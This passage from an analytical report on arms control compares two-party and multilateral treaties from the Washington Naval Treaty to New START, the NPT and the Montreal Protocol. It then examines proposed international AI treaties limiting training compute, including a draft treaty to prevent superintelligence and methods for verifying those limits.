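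These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the theory important, but the figure measures spending rather than the share of failed negotiations, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, especially to hawks who reject any treaty they think a rival could break. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks would have less to object to if states could safely accept stricter inspections.

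States can sometimes reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. Independent inspectors could report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to believe that none of them was a spy. Satellites can replace some on-site inspections. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

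Vaynman's book adds that doubt about a rival can help states reach a deal. Suppose a state gains 3 from a successful deal, loses 5 if its rival cheats and there are no inspections, and loses 1 if inspections catch the cheating early. A state that is 90% sure its rival will cheat won't sign even with inspections, since it would expect to lose 0.6. If a political upheaval in the rival country makes it 50% sure instead, it would expect to gain 1 from a deal with inspections, but still lose 1 from a deal without them. So deals can become possible when a rival's politics are unsettled, before anyone knows whether its intentions have changed.

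### Weapons with civilian twins

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, and states don't want to give those up. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this overlap makes some technologies much harder to limit than others. They assess 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use each one.

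They judge whether an observer could tell civilian and military uses apart by what the technology looks like, how people make it, where a state deploys it, and how quickly a state could convert it to military use. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike. If the technology is widespread, that access also exposes more unrelated secrets, because an inspector checking one weapon sees much of the country's military and industry.

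| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: inspections expose a lot, but states can manage with limited ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a deal needs intrusive inspections, which states can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost every attempt has failed |

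Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". In space, for instance, a net for clearing debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites. An inspector would have to learn a great deal about the net to know what it was for, and the owner would have to reveal much about its other work in space.

A technology's place in the table can change. Vaynman and Volpe now count aircraft among the technologies whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, but in the 1920s the great powers gave up on limiting air forces partly because a country could convert airliners into bombers. Their evidence comes from qualitative case studies, so the results depend on their judgement about where each technology belongs. They also set aside politics, which can prevent an agreement even over a weapon that is easy to count.

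### Two parties or many

Most of these models involve two states. A treaty among more states needs the consent of every state whose refusal would ruin it. If each state independently has an 80% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them accept is 64% for two states, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Negotiators can change the text to suit a reluctant state, but a concession to one may lose the support of another.

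Cheating is also harder to trace with more parties. A state that has kept the limits knows who broke them if there is only one other party, but if there are four others, traces of a secret weapons test may leave it with four suspects. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued that large numbers also make punishment harder. States that respond to a breach by abandoning the limits hurt everyone who complied, and each would prefer that another state take on the burden of imposing sanctions.

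The economist Mancur Olson explained that large groups often fail to provide what all their members want because each member can leave the effort to the others. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, asks which agreements can last despite this incentive. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

The example of five developers also applies to states deciding whether to arm. Each state's restraint adds 1 to everyone's payoff, while arming adds 2.5 to a state's own. If three of the five sign a treaty, each member gets 3. If one left, the other two would get only 2 each by holding back, so they would arm as well, and the state that left would get only 2.5, so it stays. If four sign, each gets 4, but a state that leaves gets 5.5, because the remaining three still gain from holding back. The treaty shrinks to three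 members however many states there are, which is 60% of five states but only 15% of twenty.

A clause that cancelled the treaty as soon as anyone left would solve this only if the other members meant to use it. If one state left a treaty of all five, the remaining four would still get 4 each by holding back and only 2.5 by arming, so they would be tempted to ignore the clause. Members could instead limit trade or technology to each other. A state would gain 1.5 by leaving, so it would stay if membership brought other benefits worth more than that. A treaty between two states doesn't have this problem, because a state that leaves has nobody else's restraint to benefit from.

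Having more than two states makes agreement easier in one way. A state that fears its rival may reject a profitable deal because the rival would profit more, and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argues that this concern for relative gains weakens as the number of states grows beyond two. Suppose a deal with B would give A 2 and B 3, and A cares only about how its gain compares with its rivals' average gain. If B is A's only rival, A would fall behind by 1, so it refuses. If A has four rivals and only B joins the deal, the rivals gain 0.75 on average, so A moves ahead by 1.25. Refusing could also leave A worse off, because if B made the same deal with C instead, A would fall behind the average by 1.25.

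This advantage disappears if A fears B far more than the others, since A would then judge the deal much as it would if B were the only other state. Larger numbers therefore help most when several states are about equally strong and can limit a deal's benefits to its members. Free riding is the bigger obstacle when outsiders benefit from the members' restraint, or when a single outsider could undo it. A rivalry between two dominant states is easier to settle by a treaty between them, provided that smaller states can't catch up and both would accept an equal deal.

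Small states may have their own reasons to resist arms limits. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* describes a statistical study by Tobias Risse, who finds that rivalry with a major power makes smaller states less supportive of arms control. He argues that major powers shape negotiations so that the limits fall more heavily on their rivals. Rivalry between two major powers has no substantial effect on their support, because it increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of limits.

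A third major power also makes it harder to set fair limits. Two states can both be satisfied with equal forces, but if each of three states insists on matching the other two combined, no limits above zero satisfy them all. If each had 100 weapons, it would face 200, and raising one state's limit to 200 would leave each of the others facing 300. Equal limits work only if each state is content to match its strongest rival and doesn't expect the other two to act together.

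In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) raises this problem for the United States, which faces Russia and China at once. He warns that forces large enough to deter one may not be large enough to deter both, and that either country might exploit an American crisis with the other. The chief American negotiator of the last nuclear treaty with Russia has suggested separate, parallel talks with the two countries. Only two states could then veto each agreement, but the number of weapons Washington could accept in one negotiation would still depend on what it expected from the other.

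## What has arms control achieved with two parties and with many?

In theory, a treaty should be easier to negotiate and enforce between two rivals than among a large group. This section uses ten treaties as a rough test. Five were between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia, one was among five naval powers, and four are open to every state. One of those four, the Montreal Protocol, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer rather than weapons, but it is included because any country could have gained by staying out while the others complied.

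### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. Each could add submarine launch tubes, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it scrapped older launchers in exchange.

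Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect them. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, explains that officials had searched intensively for ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), published by FAS, each side relied on its own surveillance and promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or hide launchers from it.

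Under the freeze, the Soviet Union gave up more growth than the United States did, at least on paper. The Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year. The United States had added none since 1967, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, says the government had no plans to add any. President Nixon did want missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target (MIRVs), and the agreement didn't limit them.

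Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", according to Kieninger's 2016 history, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. By the White House's count in June 1972, American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. The Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. At that rate they would have closed the gap in about four and a half years if the American total had not grown. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, says that the freedom to add MIRVs and modernise missiles made the arms race worse. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both sides kept to its limits while they negotiated a successor. They signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never approved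 it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, limited missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, so both agreed to remain vulnerable. Each could defend two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* reports that the United States shut its own site within months of activating it in October 1975, because it cost too much for the little protection it gave. The treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002, arguing that it kept the country from building defences against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which had signed it.

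The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. In return for giving up more than twice as many, the Soviet Union secured the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could have reached its territory within minutes.

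A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile is proof of a violation. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* says the superpowers had never used extensive on-site inspections to verify a treaty before this one. The right to inspect ended in 2001, a decade after they destroyed the missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. NATO says all its members agree that this missile violated the treaty, but Russia denies it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019. BloombergQuint's *Why U.S. May End Reagan Pact on Nukes Aimed at Europe* reports that Trump's adviser John Bolton also complained that the treaty did nothing about the growing threat from China. After 1991 the members extended the treaty to 12 Soviet successor states, according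 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, but China never joined.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) took nine years to negotiate and came into force in 1994. It cut each side's long-range forces from about 10,000 warheads to 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. To avoid looking inside every missile, negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty and sent their nuclear weapons to Russia. START I expired on schedule in 2009. A second START treaty would have banned land-based MIRVs, more than 20 years after Smith asked for a ban, but it never came into force. Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

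New START, in force from February 2011, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the host country could cover to protect the design as long as the number stayed visible. Inspectors therefore learned whether the declared number was true and little else. The rule for bombers was much looser, counting each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. A country with 60 bombers could therefore have had more than 900 uncounted weapons ready for them.

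New START stopped working before it expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, and three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation. In 2025 he offered to keep to the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump didn't take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

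### A third arsenal

Trump wants China in any new treaty. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China's ambassador Shen Jian answered in February that it was not "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to expect his country to join three-way talks, because its arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest ones (TAG24, *US holds nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*). Russia wants any agreement to take account of British and French weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026).

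On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Xinhua published their joint statement as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only one of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons, but no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals.

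The Arms Control Association points out in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a new policy. That same morning Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. At the start of December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

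A third arsenal makes every simple formula unacceptable to at least one country. A freeze at present numbers would leave China permanently far behind. Cutting all three arsenals by the same percentage would shrink the gaps but keep the ratios. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its forces. The actual room for growth would be even larger, because New START counted only deployed warheads, while the figure of 600 covers China's whole arsenal.

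The demands that Washington and Moscow might make of each other are also incompatible. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, Britain and France together. Call the American, Russian and Chinese totals *U*, *R* and *C*, and the combined British and French total *A*. Then

*U* = *R* + *C* and *R* = *U* + *A*,

so *U* = *U* + *A* + *C*, which is possible only if China, Britain and France have no weapons at all. One of the two large powers would have to accept less than it wanted.

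Negotiators faced a small version of this problem in 1972, when the Soviet delegation claimed the right to build more submarines if America's allies enlarged their fleets. The American delegation rejected the claim twice, but both sides signed the agreement anyway. By the Soviet count, the allies accounted for only nine submarines with 144 launch tubes, while the agreement allowed the Soviet Union 950 tubes. Two large powers can leave a third arsenal out of a treaty while it is small, but China's is now too large for the United States to ignore.

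The Arms Control Association's editorial proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow return to talks on a successor to New START. A freeze would postpone the argument about the ratios between countries' forces, but China would have to stop building before knowing its final share.

### Five navies and a ratio

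In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. The powers scrapped dozens of old or unfinished ships and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to accept the lower figure. Negotiations often fail because the parties lack this kind of private information. In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

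The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it began building a new capital ship or aircraft carrier and how large it would be, and foreign naval officers could see the ships for themselves.

The rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, so the powers began building ships of almost exactly that size. A 1927 conference failed to agree on cruiser numbers. In 1930 the three largest navies capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused those limits. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were also heavier than their governments admitted.

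Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as both an insult and a danger. Japan demanded equality and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. Meanwhile, Britain agreed separately to let Germany, which was outside the treaty, build a navy of up to 35% of British tonnage. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Japan had accepted a ratio that reflected the balance of power in 1922, and it left the treaty once it expected to do better outside.

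### Treaties open to every state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, avoids the problem of ratios by openly treating states unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs. Every other member promised never to acquire any. In exchange, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either, and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's editorial says that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years, which has left many of the states without weapons feeling cheated.

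Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give of their nuclear material. For two decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it. The agency then gained wider powers in states that agreed to them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

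Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The NPT isn't the only reason for the difference, since the United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan and pressured others, including Taiwan and South Korea, not to build weapons. But some members gave up actual weapons. South Africa dismantled six and joined the treaty in 1991.

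The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and storage of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, before the negotiations ended. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

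Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats, because a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between checking and secrecy, which has blocked inspections ever since.

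The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors watched their destruction. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. Investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chlorine and sarin, and in 2021 the other members took away its vote.

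Because private companies own most chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention works through national law. Each member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids, and must be able to let inspectors into private factories. This gives governments a chance to weaken the convention when they implement it. The American law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Courts can also narrow such laws. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the American law did not apply to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, because Congress had not meant it to cover ordinary local crimes.

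The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers an even larger private industry. It required members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later many similar chemicals. It limits each country's production and its consumption, counted as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by moving its factories abroad. Governments impose the limits on companies through their own laws. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, gave companies allowances to make or import CFCs and reduced those allowances over time.

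Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would still have benefited from a healthier ozone layer, so its negotiators made staying out expensive. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or, later, buy products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a fund paid for by richer ones. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries left to trade these goods with. Every UN member has now joined. It also helped that the largest CFC maker, the American company DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

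The Montreal Protocol relies on national reports, but anyone with the right instruments can check them by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

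### Ten treaties compared

| Treaty and years in force | Members | What it limited | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972–77 | 2 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Expired after the race had moved to warheads |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | 2 | Missile defences | Satellites | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | 2, plus Soviet successor states | One class of missile, to zero | Inspections until 2001, satellites | Collapsed over a Russian missile |
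| START I, 1994–2009 | 5, after the Soviet break-up | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections, satellites | Expired after both sides had made the cuts |
| New START, 2011–26 | 2 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections until 2020, satellites | Expired without a successor |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1923–36 | 5 | Tonnage of capital ships and carriers | Reports, foreign observers | Japan withdrew |
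| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | About 190 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Inspections of civilian material | Four nuclear states outside it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Nearly 190 | Germ weapons, to zero | None | Large Soviet breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | 193 | Chemical weapons, to zero | Inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, Syrian breach |
| Montreal Protocol, since 1989 | 198 | Ozone-damaging chemicals | National reports, air samples | Almost complete phase-out |

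### Are two parties easier than many?

The two-party treaties have not lasted longer than those with many parties. All five treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended, while four of the five with more parties are still in force. Two parties did not always agree faster, either. START I took nine years to negotiate, while the multilateral Montreal Protocol took about nine months.

None of the four large treaties that survived requires rivals to agree on a ratio between the amounts they keep. The chemical and biological conventions ban the weapons outright, so every member has the same limit. The NPT divides states into two groups and does not balance the arsenals of the five that kept their weapons. The Montreal Protocol gives poorer countries more time, but all are moving toward zero. The Washington Naval Treaty did set a ratio among several powers, and it broke down over that ratio.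 So the advantage of having only two parties may be real for the narrower task of balancing forces that both sides intend to keep.

A treaty between two powers is simple only while neither is much afraid of other countries, and such fears help to explain why the two-party treaties ended. The American government cited rogue states when it left the ABM Treaty. It cited China when it said that the INF Treaty was outdated and that New START needed a replacement.

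A list of treaties makes arms control among many states look more successful than it has been, because it leaves out the talks that produced no treaty. About 60 states met in Geneva in 1932 to negotiate general disarmament. Germany withdrew the following year, and the conference ended without an agreement.

### Does verification decide success?

The best evidence for verification comes from comparing the biological and chemical conventions. Both ban a class of weapon that industry could make in secret. Under the biological convention, which has no inspectors, one member ran a huge illegal programme for almost two decades. Inspectors helped to destroy the declared stocks under the chemical convention. But Moscow had always refused inspections on Soviet soil, so the choice in 1972 was probably between a biological convention without inspectors and none at all.

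Other agreements, however, have worked without on-site inspections. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years without them, twice as long as New START did with them. The naval powers had no inspectors and mostly respected the limit on battleships. Rivals can observe missile-defence radars and battleships from a distance, and air samples can reveal CFC emissions. Inspectors matter most when the banned item is small or looks harmless.

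Catching a cheat doesn't always restore compliance. In 1992 nuclear inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but the country had a bomb 14 years later. Syria kept using chemical weapons after investigators had named it as responsible for attacks. In both cases a powerful ally or the fear of war limited what other states would do, so the penalty stayed below the gain from cheating. Exposure was enough to stop illegal CFC production in China, because the government had little to lose by closing a few factories.

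### Do states limit only what they don't want?

Several cases fit the cynical view that states limit only the weapons they do not want. The United States gave up biological weapons before it negotiated a ban on them, froze its number of missile silos when it had no plan to build more, and closed the one missile defence site it was allowed. It wanted MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can hit separate targets) and kept them. According to Kieninger, Nixon told his advisers in 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves".

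States have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they wanted, and the INF Treaty is the clearest example. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed hundreds of modern missiles that it had spent the previous decade deploying. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan stopped work on battleships that their admirals badly wanted. South Africa gave up finished nuclear bombs, though by then its government expected to hand over power and had less use for them. The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging example, because a state that expects to cheat undetected can agree to give up a weapon it wants very much.

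The claim is also hard to test, because people can always say afterwards that a state must not have wanted whatever it gave up. Only evidence from before the deal can settle it, and that evidence can be ambiguous. The Soviets were adding 200 missiles a year when the SALT freeze began, but American officials conceded in their 1972 talking points that the Soviets may not have planned to build any more. A state may still accept a deal on a weapon it wants, depending on whether it fears its rival's weapon more than it values its own.

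### How much ten cases can prove

Six of the ten treaties have ended, including all five between Washington and Moscow. If the six endings were random, the chance that they would include all five is 1 in 42. This is weaker evidence that treaties with more parties last longer than it appears, because the calculation assumes ten independent cases. The same leaders signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on the same day, and New START replaced START I. Three of the five also had expiry dates from the start, while three of the four surviving treaties never had one and the fourth, the NPT, had one until its members removed it in 1995. Part of the difference in lifespan therefore comes from how the treaties were drafted.

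Two-party and many-party treaties also differ in ways other than the number of parties. The two-party treaties all concern nuclear forces and the same two states, so they can't show whether the results came from having two parties, from the nature of nuclear weapons, or from the Cold War and its end. Even the comparison of the biological and chemical conventions is imperfect, because governments finished negotiating the chemical one after the Soviet Union had collapsed. India and Pakistan, the obvious second pair of nuclear rivals, offer little help in separating these causes. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites, but have never agreed to limit the weapons themselves.

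## What would a treaty on AI restrict, and could it be checked?

Many past arms treaties limited weapons that one country could count from outside another's borders, such as missile launchers and battleships. Nobody can measure a model's capability before its developer trains it, so most proposals for an AI treaty limit the computing power used in training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) treat such a limit as a substitute for requiring developers to show that each model is safe, which they would prefer but think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a treaty, and the best-developed proposal since then goes much further.

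### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would therefore stop developers from making general-purpose models more capable until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades.

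| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Training a frontier model now takes about 10²⁷ calculations, so the ban would start at a thousandth of that. Scher and his co-authors chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods keep yielding more powerful models from the same amount of computation. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones.

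To enforce these limits, each country would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored building. Companies could still own the chips and run old models on them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run on an unregistered cluster of that size would be very slow.

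The draft is inconsistent about when registration would be complete. It gives countries 120 days from its entry into force, but under the timeline in an appendix, the authorities would find clusters of more than 100 chips by day 100 and smaller ones only within two years. A hidden cluster of 99 H100s could reach 10²⁴ calculations in about four months, so its owner could finish six forbidden runs before the search was due to end. The draft also has no article on how many countries must ratify it before it enters into force.

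The draft also restricts research, since better methods could make up for missing chips. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But millions of people have the basic skills, and an American ban on publishing would face a free-speech challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

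The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only when both agree. This makes the treaty easier to negotiate, but it lets either country veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the danger of superintelligence, proposes a council of 15 that can order an inspection by majority vote. That would be a better check on cheating, but neither country would readily let others send inspectors into its data centres. Under the two-country version, each government would have to rely on its own spies and satellites whenever the other blocked an inspection.

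### States that stay out or leave

Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI argues that this would hold back most countries, because the United States, China and their allies control almost every stage of chip production, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power. If an outsider still seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb them.

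The same post concedes that a partial treaty would let reckless rivals gain on careful ones, as a slowdown by one country would. A few researchers who moved abroad could also greatly help an outsider, and research outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. This rule would probably fail in the most important case, when a government wants to leave because it suspects its rival of cheating. That government would have to disarm before leaving, while the rival kept its chips, so it would have good reason to break the treaty instead.

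*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues much more fully for the danger of superintelligence than for a treaty being the best remedy or for states needing one now. Someone could accept the danger and still prefer a national law or a less drastic treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) allows for a gradual approach. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs and test ways to check limits, and only later ban anything. Governments that wanted only a slower pace could stop partway.

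### A limit on pace

A treaty on pace could use the same registers and inspectors but set a higher limit, which would also be easier to check. The table extends MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to show how many H100s a developer would need to reach each limit within a year. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' judgement that outsiders can easily find 100,000 chips in one place, and probably 10,000, but would struggle to find fewer than 100.

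| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Could a rival find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 32 | Very hard |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | Hard |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | Uncertain |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | Probably |

A limit near the present frontier would therefore need far less intrusive inspections than MIRI's ban, as long as inspectors could also catch a developer that split a training run among several small sites. But it would still let developers build models up to today's scale and make them more capable with better methods.

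A treaty could instead adopt the waiting period that Amodei proposed for AI-assisted research, but two rival states would find it much harder to check than a limit on training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which leaves a recognisable pattern. A model doing research runs the same way as one answering customers, so an inspector would have to read its work to tell the difference.

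Scher and colleagues accept that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden work. They could set the harder problem aside because models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to do so. If he is right, a treaty that checks only training would miss the kind of progress that worries him most.

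### How inspectors would check it

The search for chips would begin with sales records, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. A large data centre also has a visible electricity supply and gives off a lot of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes methods a country can use without permission, such as satellite surveillance, from those that require the other side to grant access. Inspectors would need permission to look inside a suspicious building, such as an aluminium smelter that could be hiding a data centre.

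Smuggled chips are the biggest gap in these records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. A secret site with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ calculations in less than three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months. A site that large would be hard to hide, but its owner could finish the smaller run before anyone found the site.

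Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. They could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, which still allow a model to answer questions but make it impractical to train a large one. They could also compare a building's power use with the work its owner declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) arranges such methods in six layers, some on the chips, some around them, and some that depend on the people who work in the building. If one layer misses a violation, another may still detect it.

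One method Baker and colleagues analyse is to repeat part of the declared work. The owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors pick some at random, run them again on computers they trust, and compare the results. Suppose 1% of the recorded jobs are false entries that hide a forbidden training run. If inspectors repeat 300 jobs, the chance that they miss every false entry is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so engineers have to make results repeatable before a mismatch can prove that an entry is false. The method also covers only work on chips that the inspectors know about.

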